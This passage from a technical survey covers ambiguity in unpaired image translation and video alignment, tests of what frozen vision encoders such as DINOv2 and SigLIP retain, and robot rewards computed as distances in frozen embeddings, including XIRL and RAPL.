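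- G(x) has the distribution of Y, and π leaves that distribution unchanged, so G′(x) has it too.
- π⁻¹ also leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so F′(y) has the distribution of X, as F(y) does.
- F′(G′(x)) = F(π⁻¹(π(G(x)))) = F(G(x)) = x.
- G′(F′(y)) = π(G(F(π⁻¹(y)))) = π(π⁻¹(y)) = y.

The new pair therefore also satisfies all the losses. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) prove an equivalent result in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*. They also prove the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ only by a map of this kind.

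For example, let X be photographs of cups and Y be drawings of cups, with half the cups in each collection full. Let π redraw every full cup as empty and every empty cup as full, without changing anything else.

| Photograph | Correct drawing | Photograph on return | Swapped drawing | Photograph on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cup | Full | Full | Empty | Full |
| Empty cup | Empty | Empty | Full | Empty |

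Both translators produce equal numbers of full and empty cups, and both return every photograph unchanged. The swapped drawings preserve all the information about whether the original cup was full. Their mutual information with its fullness is 0.693 nats, and a classifier trained on them could predict it with 100% accuracy. But a reward for full cups learned from real drawings will reward the empty cups when applied to the swapped ones. Probes and mutual information can't detect this error, because neither depends on which drawing stands for which cup.

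If 70% of the cups in both collections were full, only 30% of the drawings would show full cups after the swap, and a discriminator could detect the difference. But swapping the empty cups with an equally common group of full ones would keep the proportions the same. Moriakov and colleagues prove that maps of this kind exist for any distribution with a continuous part, which image collections typically have because size and lighting vary continuously.

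Moriakov and colleagues also showed that a network can learn such a map. They trained CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, where the natural solution is to change nothing. The network instead learned to permute the digits, for example turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2. If the ten digits were equally common and handwriting style were independent of the digit, all 10! (3,628,800) permutations would have zero loss. Zhu and colleagues saw CycleGAN make similar errors, sometimes swapping the labels for trees and buildings. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture, as well as the loss, affects how often this happens.

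### Extra constraints that reduce the ambiguity

Zhu and colleagues noticed that CycleGAN often turned daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets. They added an identity loss, E‖G(y) − y‖ + E‖F(x) − x‖, which penalises a translator for changing a picture that already belongs to its target collection. This helped preserve the paintings' colours.

The identity loss only weakly discourages swaps that alter few pixels. Moriakov and colleagues consider a swap φ of the source pictures and give the identity loss a weight α. If G and F have zero loss apart from the identity term, and undoing the swap does not stretch the distances between pictures, the swap can raise the total loss by at most 2α·E‖φ(x) − x‖. Exchanging full cups for empty ones changes only the pixels inside the cup, so it would raise the loss only slightly.

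Brain scans gave a similar result. Without the identity loss, flipping the translated scans left to right barely changed the loss, although it clearly changed how well they matched the true scans. Giving the identity loss more weight made the flip raise the loss more, but did not always improve the match. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN between very different kinds of image in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

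A few matched pairs can help much more. If the only alternative to the correct translation is the swap, one photograph of a full cup paired with its drawing rules out the swap. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for translations that act locally in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*. Their main condition is that for every input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, there is a group of output values that all depend on that input and have no other input in common. They choose the translator with the fewest dependencies between inputs and outputs from all the invertible ones that match the distributions and the known pair.

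The proof first shows that the remaining wrong solutions can only reorder the input values and transform each one separately. Matching the distributions then leaves a finite number of possible transformations, and a randomly chosen pair rules out every wrong solution with probability one.

In an experiment with digits rotated by 90 degrees, the method had an average error of 0.20 with one pair, compared with 0.60 for CycleGAN and 0.35 for an earlier method that uses every digit's label. Rotation suits the theory because each output pixel depends on a single input pixel. The method needed ten pairs to turn outlines of shoes into rotated photographs. The perceptual distance from the true photographs was 0.32, compared with 0.65 for CycleGAN and 0.29 for the earlier method, which used the type of every shoe. Shrestha and colleagues say the method needed more pairs partly because real images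 meet the condition only approximately.

### Matching moments across videos

Temporal cycle-consistency applies the round trip to two videos of the same task, such as pouring a drink. The method comes from Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*. An encoder turns the frames of one video into embeddings u₁, u₂ and so on, and the frames of the other into v₁, v₂ and so on. Starting from frame n of the first video, the program computes a soft nearest neighbour in the second, which is an average of its embeddings weighted towards the closest ones:

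ṽ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(−‖uₙ − vⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖uₙ − vₖ‖²).

It then goes back to the first video, giving frame k the weight βₖ = exp(−‖ṽ − uₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖ṽ − uⱼ‖²). The weighted average of the frame indices is μ = Σₖ kβₖ, and the loss is (μ − n)².

In *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) use this form of the loss to learn rewards for robots. Dwibedi and colleagues' final version also penalises returns that are spread over many frames. A classifier on that version's frozen embeddings identified the phase of a pour, such as lifting the bottle, 91.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the plain squared error.

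The encoder can discard a difference in care that lasts the whole video without raising the squared error. Suppose a careful pour has three frames with embeddings (0, 0), (3, 0) and (6, 0), where the first number records progress and the second records carelessness. A careless pour has embeddings (0, d), (3, d) and (6, d). From the middle frame of the careful pour, the squared distances to the careless frames are 9 + d², d² and 9 + d². Every weight therefore contains the factor exp(−d²), which cancels when the program divides by the sum. The same happens on the way back, so the loss is the same for every value of d, including d = 0, where the two pours have identical embeddings.

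The encoder can't discard progress, because if all three frames had the same embedding, every cycle would return to the average index, 2, and the loss would be 1 for the first and last frames.

Now suppose the drink spills only in the last frame of the careless pour, whose embeddings are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (6, d). The spill's soft nearest neighbour in the careful video is almost exactly (6, 0). If d is 4, the squared distance from there is 16 to the spill but only 9 to the middle frame, so the trip ends at frame 2 and the loss is about 1. If d is 1, the trip returns to frame 3 and the loss is almost zero. The loss therefore penalises a prominent record of the spill but barely penalises a faint one. Kumar and colleagues explain that alignment requires features that appear in most of the videos and in a consistent order. An occasional spill meets neither condition.

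An encoder may retain some of what the loss does not require. Dwibedi and colleagues tracked a video of an attempted bench press through the embedding space, and its distance from the usual path rose sharply when the movement stopped resembling a normal lift. But this is a single example of a large departure, so it is weak evidence that the encoder would distinguish a slightly careless pour from a careful one.

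Matching video frames also has an ambiguity like CycleGAN's. Any one-to-one matching returns every frame to itself, including one that pairs the start of each video with the end of the other. But the same encoder processes both videos, so frames that look alike tend to get similar embeddings. On the pouring videos, the agreement in order was 0.85, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

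### Round trips through embeddings and captions

Translating between the embeddings of two text encoders without matched pairs raises the same problem as translating between photographs and maps. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) addresses this problem with vec2vec, which maps the outputs of different text encoders into a shared space and preserves their geometry. When vec2vec translated a text's embedding, the target encoder's closest embedding was that of the same text 99% of the time for one target encoder and 95% for another.

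Preserving the geometry probably removes most of the ambiguity. Swapping texts about cooking with equally common texts about football might leave the overall distribution unchanged, but it would move the cooking texts away from those about restaurants. Similarity alone is a poor test of a translation. For the second target encoder, a method based on optimal transport, which maps one set of points onto another with as little total movement as possible, produced translations with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct embeddings. This was close to vec2vec's 0.87, but the translations almost never picked out the right text. Even a perfect translation could not restore a feature that the original encoder had dropped.

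Round trips can also supply preference labels, which record which of two outputs is better. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) does this for text-to-image models. The model generates many images for one prompt, and LLaVA captions each. Each image's score is the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of its caption and the prompt. The higher-scoring image in a pair is labeled as preferred, so no person has to compare them.

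If the prompt is "a dog chasing a ball", an image that LLaVA captions "a dog running after a ball" should score higher than one it captions "a dog beside a ball". But the score depends on the image only through its caption, so if a third image shows a dog with five legs and LLaVA gives it the same caption as the first, the two images get the same score. Training on these preferences can therefore teach only the distinctions that appear in the captions and that the sentence encoder preserves. Someone who cares about the number of legs would have to label those images separately.

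## Whether a missing distinction is absent or only hard to read

Much of the evidence for lost features comes from linear probes, match scores and small networks. As the toy embedding showed, a low score on such a test can't prove that an encoder has erased a detail. Since late 2025, researchers have run experiments that better distinguish erased details from those that are only hard to read. The results suggest that encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP keep much more detail than their pooled embeddings reveal, although colour and fine texture fade in the last layers.

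### Rebuilding pictures from frozen features

One way to test whether a detail is absent from an encoder's output is to reconstruct the picture from that output. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this with DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP2, a later version of SigLIP, in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*. These encoders divide a picture into small patches and output a vector for each one, called a patch token. The researchers froze the encoders and trained a decoder to turn 256 patch tokens back into a picture. The decoder could restore only details that the tokens contained or that it could guess from them. For comparison, the researchers used SD-VAE, an autoencoder trained for reconstruction and used in many image generators.

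They measured quality by rFID, the Fréchet inception distance between the original pictures and their reconstructions. A pretrained classifier turns every picture into a vector of features. If the originals' features have mean m and covariance matrix S, and the reconstructions' features have mean m′ and covariance matrix S′, then

rFID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(S + S′ − 2(SS′)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better, and zero means that the two collections have the same mean and covariance.

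| Encoder | rFID | Linear probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

MAE's result is not very surprising, since it is trained to reconstruct pixels. But DINOv2 and SigLIP2 also scored better than SD-VAE, which contradicts the common view that encoders trained for recognition are useless for reconstruction. A larger decoder lowered DINOv2's rFID from 0.58 to 0.49, so some of the remaining error came from the decoder. Changing the encoder's size made little difference.

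The comparison favours the frozen encoders. DINOv2's 256 tokens contain 768 numbers each, or 196,608 in all, as many as there are colour values in a 256-by-256-pixel picture. SD-VAE compresses the same picture to 4,096 numbers. The experiment therefore shows that patch tokens can preserve a great deal, but it does not show that a single vector of 768 numbers could.

### How a decoder can invent detail

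rFID compares two collections and never checks a reconstruction against its own original. If a decoder answered every photograph with a different photograph from the same collection, its rFID would be zero.

Training also encourages the decoder to invent details missing from the embedding. Zheng and colleagues combined pixel error with a measure of perceptual similarity and an adversarial loss like CycleGAN's. In the toy embedding from the first section, nothing records whether a cup is red or blue. A decoder trained on squared error alone would minimise that error by making every cup purple, the average of the two. A discriminator could easily distinguish purple cups from real ones, so an adversarial loss pushes the decoder to produce red or blue cups instead. If the colour depends on some incidental detail, such as the grain of the counter, about half the cups come out red. The collection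 looks right and rFID barely changes, even though half the cups have the wrong colour.

A pixel-by-pixel comparison reveals such guesses. If red and blue are a distance D apart, coloring every cup purple gives a squared error of D²/4 per cup. Guessing red or blue makes the picture look better, but it gives an error of D² on the half of the cups it gets wrong, so the average is D²/2, twice the error of purple.

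The usual pixel measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE) decibels when colour values run from 0 to 255 and MSE is the mean squared error. Higher is better. *DecQ* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares Zheng and colleagues' DINOv2 autoencoder with SD-VAE on both measures. The rFIDs were close, at 0.69 and 0.61, but the PSNRs were 19.13 and 26.90 decibels, which correspond to typical errors of about 28 and 12 colour levels. The DINOv2 autoencoder's squared error was therefore about six times as large. Ideal guessing would only double the squared error, as with the cups, so it can't explain the whole gap. Either the last layer's tokens hold less colour and texture, or they hold it in a form that this decoder failed to read.

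Other researchers found the same shortfall. In *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the DINOv2 autoencoder had a PSNR of 19.20, compared with 26.18 for a different purpose-built autoencoder, and made visible errors in faces and lettering. An image editor built on its features was good at identifying which person an instruction referred to, but it altered details that should have stayed the same. *DINO-Tok* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports colour shifts and missing texture, and describes many reconstructions as closer to "semantic substitutions" than to faithful copies, meaning that the decoder draws the right kind of object but not the one in the photograph.

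A decoder trained only on squared error isn't rewarded for inventing detail, so its output is better evidence of what the features contain. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders on 115,000 photographs. SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions than SigLIP's at all four resolutions tested. The two encoders share an architecture, but SigLIP2's training adds captioning, self-distillation and the prediction of masked regions to the contrastive loss. However, the researchers scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the original in CLIP's or SigLIP2's embedding, and that score can miss visible differences, as the CLIP-blind pairs showed.

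Their evidence on colour is more direct. They swapped the red and blue channels of many photographs and looked for a single matrix that would turn each original patch token into the token for the recoloured version. An orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, was enough. When they applied it to the tokens of a new photograph, the decoder reconstructed that photograph with red and blue exchanged. No fixed matrix could do this if the tokens had lost the difference between red and blue. So the patch tokens of an encoder trained largely on captions keep at least the broad colours, though perhaps not exact shades.

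### Detail in earlier layers

Most users see only the output of an encoder's last layer. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead sums the outputs of several layers of a frozen DINOv3 encoder. The sum is the same size as the last layer's output and needs no training. With 23 of the 24 layers, reconstruction improved: rFID fell from 0.60 to 0.18 and PSNR rose from 18.93 to 27.03 decibels, about the level that Wang and colleagues measured for SD-VAE. A linear probe for ImageNet classes was almost as accurate on the sum as on the last layer alone, at 85.2% compared with 85.4%.

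Smaller additions also improve reconstruction. Wang and colleagues trained eight extra vectors to gather detail from four earlier layers of DINOv2, which raised its PSNR from 19.13 to 22.76. Jia and colleagues attached the features of one shallow layer to those of the last and reached an rFID of 0.28.

The first layers have hardly processed the picture, so finding a texture there shows only that the encoder has not yet discarded it, not that training taught the encoder to keep it. A texture that fades in later layers is still lost, or at least much harder to recover, for anyone who uses only the last layer. The experiments also do not settle how much information the last layer lacks. Singh and colleagues improved their reconstructions further by training the decoder on additional pictures, including ones with text and faces, while the encoder stayed frozen. The decoder may therefore have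 caused some of the garbled lettering in earlier work.

Detail missing from the last layer can matter in practice. Singh and colleagues trained a model to predict what a moving robot's camera would see over the next 16 seconds. When the model used only the last layer, the number of windows on a building could change from one predicted frame to the next. A version that combined several layers cut a standard measure of video error from 312 to 106. That version included other changes, but the researchers attribute much of the gain to the earlier layers.

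### Patch tokens and the pooled embedding

Many applications use a pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole picture, instead of the individual patch tokens. This vector is either the average of the patch tokens or a separate summary that the encoder computes. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, tested how much information is lost in pooling. They used the same frozen SigLIP encoder throughout and changed only how a probe received the encoder's output.

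In their main task, each picture contained one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target was a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, and the probe had to identify both its colour and its shape. Other objects shared the target's colour or its shape, but never both. Each picture also had a second version in which the target swapped colour or shape with another object, which left the number of objects of each colour and shape unchanged. The probe's answer counted as correct only if it was right for both versions.

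The probe received either one of the two pooled embeddings or the output of a "foveated" readout, which averages the patch tokens using weights learned from the task. This readout can give most of the weight to a few patches, but it isn't given the target's location. As an upper bound, the probe was also given an average of only the tokens at the target's true location. The table gives the percentage of pairs the probe got right.

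| Task | Chance | Encoder's summary | Plain average | Foveated | True location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape of the target | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 93.5 | 99.3 |
| Shape only, all objects black | 25 | 53.6 | 58.9 | 93.7 | 97.9 |
| Colours of two objects in a photograph | 1 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 17.0 | 33.0 |

When the target appeared alone, every readout was at least 99.6% accurate. The pooled embeddings failed only in clutter, and the patch tokens still contained the answer.

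Averaging over patches explains much of the failure. If changing the target affects M of the N patch tokens and leaves the others nearly unchanged, the plain average moves by only about M/N of the average shift in the affected tokens. The target was 14 pixels wide, the same as a patch, so it overlapped at most four of the 729 patches, and the average moved by about half a percent of that shift. Every other object also contributes to the average. In the pooled embeddings, variation from irrelevant objects was 7 to 15 times as large as the effect of changing the target, while in the foveated readout it was only about 0.3 times as large. Pooling therefore shrinks a readable feature, and rescaling can't easily recover it because it also amplifies the variation from the other objects.

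The photographs give weaker evidence. The probe received two questions about one picture, such as the colour of the upper animal and the colour of the lower one, and the question set the location of the foveated readout. With this readout, the probe answered both correctly four times as often as with pooled embeddings. But even with the true location, it scored only 33%. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute this mainly to inaccurate labels and multicoloured objects, so it is hard to say how much colour information the tokens had lost.

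Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured in bits how much an encoder records about which features belong together. Their pictures contained 18 objects, chosen from 64 combinations of colour and shape. Let O be the list of which combinations are present and Z the encoder's output. The binding information is the mutual information

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where H(O | Z) is the uncertainty about the list that remains once Z is known. H(O) was 39.9 bits, and the researchers estimated H(O | Z) from the losses of several kinds of probe on DINOv2.

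| Encoder output | Probe | Information found (bits) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Linear | 5.7 | 14.3% |
| Summary | Quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% |
| Summary | Deep network | 19.4 | 48.5% |
| Patch tokens | Attention | 36.8 | 92.2% |

Part of this information is only about which colours and shapes occur somewhere in the picture. Without that part, the linear probe found 0.3 bits in the summary and the deep network found 13.9. A quadratic probe, which can multiply one entry of the embedding by another, recovered most of what the deep network found. Someone who tried only a linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the summary contains almost no information about which colour goes with which shape.

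Huang and colleagues' deep probe recovered almost half of the binding information from a pooled embedding, while Michalkiewicz and colleagues' probe did hardly better than chance. But Michalkiewicz and colleagues used a tiny target, a different encoder, and 6,000 training images instead of 39,200. Their probe's 3% score is therefore weak evidence that the pooled embedding lacked the information, although it does show that an engineer with a few thousand examples could not extract it.

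### Which patches belong together

An encoder can also record that two patches are parts of the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict this from pairs of patch tokens, using photographs with labelled objects (*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*).

A linear probe is badly suited to testing whether tokens encode that two patches belong to the same animal. Suppose one number in each token is 1 on a dog and −1 on a cat. The two numbers add up to 2 or −2 for patches of the same animal and to 0 for patches of different animals. A linear probe can't separate these cases because 0 lies between −2 and 2, and no single cutoff separates it from both. A probe that multiplies the two numbers can, because it gets 1 for the same animal and −1 for different ones.

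Quadratic probes outperformed linear ones from the middle layers of DINOv2 onwards. The best accuracy was 90.2% for DINOv2, 84.2% for an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%. With DINOv2's tokens, the probe also distinguished two cars of the same make and model, so it was not just recognising kinds of object.

MAE scored worst on this probe, although its tokens gave the best reconstructions in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. If a person can see where one object ends and the next begins in an image decoded from the tokens, the tokens together must contain that information. The probe uses only two tokens at a time, so MAE's low score most likely means that the grouping is hard to read from pairs. Reconstruction training puts little pressure on the encoder to make it easier.

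### What a probe can establish

Huang and colleagues prove a simple identity that limits what anyone can conclude from a failed probe. If a probe predicts O from Z, its expected cross-entropy loss is

L = H(O | Z) + D,

where D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones and is never negative. The loss can therefore only overstate the remaining uncertainty, and H(O) − L is a minimum for the information in the embedding. This holds for deep probes as well as linear ones, so the figure of 48.5% for DINOv2's summary is a floor.

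Changing one feature of the input and leaving everything else alone is a better test of absence. If the embedding stays exactly the same, no probe can recover the feature. Encoders seldom give identical outputs for two different pictures, so in practice the change in the embedding has to be compared with variation from other causes, as in Michalkiewicz and colleagues' comparison.

A probe's success can also be misleading, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself. Raw pixels contain every visible feature of a picture, and a deep network trained on them might well learn to count the windows of a house, but we would learn nothing about any encoder from that. Similarly, if patch tokens allow a good reconstruction, a large enough probe with enough labels could learn almost any visual task from them. Its success would prove that the information is present, but not that the encoder helped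 extract it.

Besides comparing the encoder with an untrained one, researchers can run the same probe on raw pixels and count only the improvement over that score. They can test the probe on new combinations of features, as Huang and colleagues did, to rule out memorisation. They can check how well the probe does without the picture. In the task with photographs, a probe given only the questions got 2.3% of pairs right, more than twice the chance rate, because some objects have typical colours.

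How strong a probe should be depends on its purpose. The strongest probe that the data can support is best for testing whether a feature is absent, but a linear probe with a realistic number of labels is more informative for someone who plans to train a linear model on the embedding.

A network may not use a feature even if it is easy to decode. To test this, Li and colleagues removed the same-object signal from the encoder's activations. Performance fell on both later tasks and the encoder's own training objective, so the network was using the signal in this case. Huang and colleagues did not run such a test, and they caution that a model built on the encoder may be unable to use what their probes found.

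### Human similarity judgements

A feature can also be present and readable but have the wrong weight. Comparison with human similarity judgements is a good test for this, because similarity depends on how much each feature counts.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared encoders with people on an odd-one-out task. People had picked which of three photographs of different objects, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, was least like the others. The data contain 1.46 million choices about 1,854 kinds of object. An encoder's choice was the photograph left over after pairing the two whose representations had the highest cosine similarity. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and even a perfect predictor would match only about 67% of them, because people often disagree with each other.

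The researchers then learned a matrix W that multiplies every embedding x before the comparison. With S(i, j) = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ), they modelled the probability that people see photographs a and b as the most similar pair as

exp(S(a, b)) / [exp(S(1, 2)) + exp(S(1, 3)) + exp(S(2, 3))],

and chose W to make the human choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

In the toy embedding, a full cup at the left end of the counter is (−10, 0.1), a full cup at the right end is (10, 0.1), and an empty cup at the right end is (10, −0.1). The two cups on the right have a cosine similarity of nearly 1, so the odd one out is the cup on the left. Such a matrix can multiply the second number by 200. The two full cups then have a similarity of 0.6 and the two cups on the right have −0.6, so the odd one out is the empty cup. The matrix only changes the weight of information that the embedding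 already contains. No matrix could make the embedding group these cups by colour, because the embedding doesn't encode colour.

With the learned matrix, the best encoders agreed with people on 60% to 61.5% of choices about objects left out of the fitting, which is about 80% of the way from chance to the ceiling. The same matrix improved agreement on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, so it had not merely memorised the first set of answers. Because a linear map cannot add information that the encoder dropped, the gains point to wrong weighting more than to absence.

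Some of the gap remained, and its size varied by concept. The matrix easily recovered similarities based on food or animals, but not those based on sport or royalty, especially in encoders trained only on ImageNet. The sport and royalty concepts might be absent from the encoders, or recovering them might need a nonlinear map, which the researchers did not try. Larger networks did not agree with people any better, but the training data and the objective clearly affected agreement.

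*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) had already proposed keeping a network's features fixed and learning only how much each one should count towards similarity. A matrix fitted to broad judgements might spoil finer distinctions, so *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) adds a second loss that keeps each picture's close neighbours close. The resulting transform agreed with people almost as well as one fitted to the judgements alone, so weighting the broad categories better need not damage local structure.

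In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues went on to change the encoders themselves. They first fitted a linear transform to a large encoder, which then matched 61.7% of human choices. They used this "teacher" to label many new triplets of ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned other encoders to match those labels.

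They tested the fine-tuned encoders on new human choices at different levels of detail. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original encoders agreed with people between 36% and 57% of the time, and fine-tuning raised this to between 66% and 69%. Agreement on distinctions within a category started higher for most encoders and improved less. One encoder had originally placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of their texture, colour or background, and fine-tuning moved them towards other animals. The fine-tuned encoders also learned to classify pictures from a single example per class better than the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons.

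Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so this improvement does not prove that each original encoder already contained the structure. The teacher is better evidence, because it needed only a linear transform of existing features. But all of these judgements concern what kind of thing a picture shows, so they are weak evidence of whether an encoder has kept details such as a hairline crack or the level of tea in a cup. Better agreement on kinds of object could even make such details harder to distinguish, because fine-tuning tended to pull pictures from the same everyday category closer together, which could include pictures of full and empty cups.

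## Rewards measured as distance or similarity in a frozen embedding

An engineer can get a reward from a frozen encoder without training anything else. They embed a picture of the goal, or a sentence describing it, and score each new observation by how close its embedding is to the goal's. Reinforcement learning then trains a robot to maximize this reward. The robot's behaviour depends on which features the encoder kept and how much a change in each one moves the embedding.

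### The error that no reward can avoid

Suppose two states have the same embedding, but a person would give them rewards r₁ and r₂ that differ by d. Any reward computed from the embedding gives both states the same score v. Since |r₁ − v| + |v − r₂| is at least d, the score is wrong by at least d/2 for at least one of the states. Setting v halfway between r₁ and r₂ minimizes the larger error and makes both errors d/2.

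A similar limit applies to the average error. Write φ(s) for the embedding of state s, r for its true reward and R for the reward computed from the embedding. Then

E[(r − R(φ(s)))²] = E[Var(r | φ(s))] + E[(E[r | φ(s)] − R(φ(s)))²].

The second term is zero if R gives each embedding the average true reward of the states that share it. The first term does not depend on R, so the lowest possible mean squared error is the average variance of the true reward given the embedding. The toy embedding of cups from the first section omits colour. If a red cup is worth 1 and a blue one 0, the best reward scores every cup 0.5 and has an error of 0.25, which is no better than scoring the cups without the picture. If a full cup is worth an extra 1, the variance of the true reward is 0.5, and the embedding accounts for half of it.

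A reward with a small average error can still mislead a robot that optimises it. Suppose a clean pour is worth 1 to a person and a spilled one 0, and 2% of the pours in the training data spill. If the embedding doesn't record whether a pour spilled, the best reward computed from it gives every pour 0.98, with a mean squared error of about 0.02. If the robot also loses a little reward for each second it takes, and careless pouring is faster, it gets the most reward by spilling every time. It then receives almost 0.98 for each pour, though each is worth 0.

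Labelling the robot's own pours would not solve the problem, because the average for this embedding would fall to 0 and the reward would discourage clean pours as much as spilled ones.

### When spilling costs less than stopping short

As the toy embedding showed, a distance reward can be almost insensitive to a feature that the encoder has kept. It can also favour the worse of two mistakes. Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup to a marked spot, and its reward is −‖φ(o) − φ(goal)‖², where o is the current image. The goal image shows the cup on the spot and a dry counter. A spill shifts the embedding by 0.05, and a placement error of 10 cm shifts it by 0.1. If the robot can either reach the spot and spill some tea or stop 10 cm short and keep the counter dry, spilling gets the higher reward, −0.0025 rather than −0.01.

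The problem is how the distance weighs the two mistakes against each other. If the shift grows in proportion to the placement error, a spill lowers the reward as much as a 5 cm placement error. An owner who thinks a spill is as bad as a one-metre error would need the spill to shift the embedding by 1, so someone would have to multiply that direction by 20. A plain distance contains no information about how the owner weighs the two mistakes. It also penalizes the robot for changes that nobody minds, such as a shadow that was not in the goal image.

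### XIRL

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) used a distance reward to teach an agent a task from videos of other agents with different bodies. For example, a person might scoop up five pens at once, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper has to move them one by one. Copying the person's movements would not help the robot, but both make progress towards the same result.

They trained an encoder with temporal cycle-consistency, the round trip between videos described earlier, and then froze it. The reward for state s is

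r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ.

The goal embedding g is the average embedding of the last frames from all the demonstration videos. The scale κ is the average distance between the first frames' embeddings and g. The encoder started from weights trained on ImageNet and output 32 numbers.

The main test was X-MAGICAL, a simulated two-dimensional sweeping task in which an agent pushes three objects into a target zone. The four agents were a short stick, a medium stick, a long stick and a round gripper with two arms. The long stick could sweep all three objects at once, while the gripper often moved them one at a time and took more than twice as long on average. Zakka and colleagues recorded 1,000 successful demonstrations by each agent. They trained the encoder on demonstrations from three of the agents and used the reward to train the fourth.

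Agents learned the task faster with XIRL than with the other learned rewards, which included a classifier that recognised final frames and two methods that learned embeddings with contrastive losses. When the demonstrations came from the same kind of agent, XIRL also beat distance in the embedding of an unmodified ImageNet encoder. It sometimes even beat the true reward, probably because the true reward measured only how many objects were in the zone, whereas XIRL's distance gave the agent feedback at every step.

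XIRL also worked with videos of people. Using an encoder trained on these videos, a simulated robot arm learned an object-pushing task faster than with an earlier method that needed human-labelled pairs of matching frames. Zakka and colleagues had not yet trained a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, on a real robot.

All the demonstrations in these experiments succeeded, and success meant only getting the objects to the right place. In one example outside that setting, a robot arm collided with a drawer it was supposed to open, and XIRL's progress reward gave it partial credit for having moved towards the drawer. That credit is useful for learning to open drawers, but it would be harmful if the collision mattered.

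### RAPL

Tian and colleagues argue that objectives such as cycle-consistency and next-state prediction use no input from the person whose preferences the robot is supposed to serve. Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), therefore trains the representation on that person's preferences.

The person ranks three videos i, j and k from best to worst. RAPL treats this as evidence that i is more similar to j than to k in the ways that matter, and models the probability of the ranking as

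exp(−d(i, j)) / [exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))].

The distance d comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to those of another at the lowest total cost. Training adjusts the encoder to maximize the probability of the observed rankings. After training, the reward for a robot's frame is minus the cost of matching it to the frames of a preferred demonstration. The reward therefore compares the robot with the whole demonstration, not only its last frame.

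They tested this on two versions of the sweeping task. In one, the user wants the robot and the object to stay out of a forbidden zone on the way to the goal. In the other, the user wants two objects pushed together instead of one at a time. The final image can be the same whether or not the robot followed these preferences. A reward based on distance to the goal may even be higher when the robot crosses the forbidden zone, because a detour keeps the object far from the goal for longer.

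RAPL learned from 150 triplets that a simulated user ranked according to the true reward. The competing cycle-consistency reward was trained on 500 demonstrations, but it gave high scores to videos that showed the robot making progress in ways the user disliked. With RAPL, robots succeeded about 80% of the time at avoiding the zone and 60% at grouping the objects, about as often as with the true reward.

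The differences were larger for a simulated robot arm that had to push objects together. RAPL reached a success rate of about 70%, while no other learned reward got much above 10% in the same training time. The table gives the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one over 100 videos, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the cluttered version, the user cares about the objects' shape but not their colour. For the last column, the researchers trained the preference-based rewards on videos of one arm and used them on another.

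| Reward | Grouping | Grouping in clutter | Grouping with another arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Reward predicted directly from preferences | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Encoder trained to fill in masked images | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The same encoder, trained further on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M, trained on video and language | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

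The last four rows use the same optimal-transport reward as RAPL, so the difference in correlation comes from the representation. RAPL started from the same kind of ImageNet encoder as the fifth row and trained only its final linear layer, which raised the correlation from −0.09 to 0.59. As with the odd-one-out judgements, the ImageNet features must have contained much of what the simulated user cared about but weighted it wrongly.

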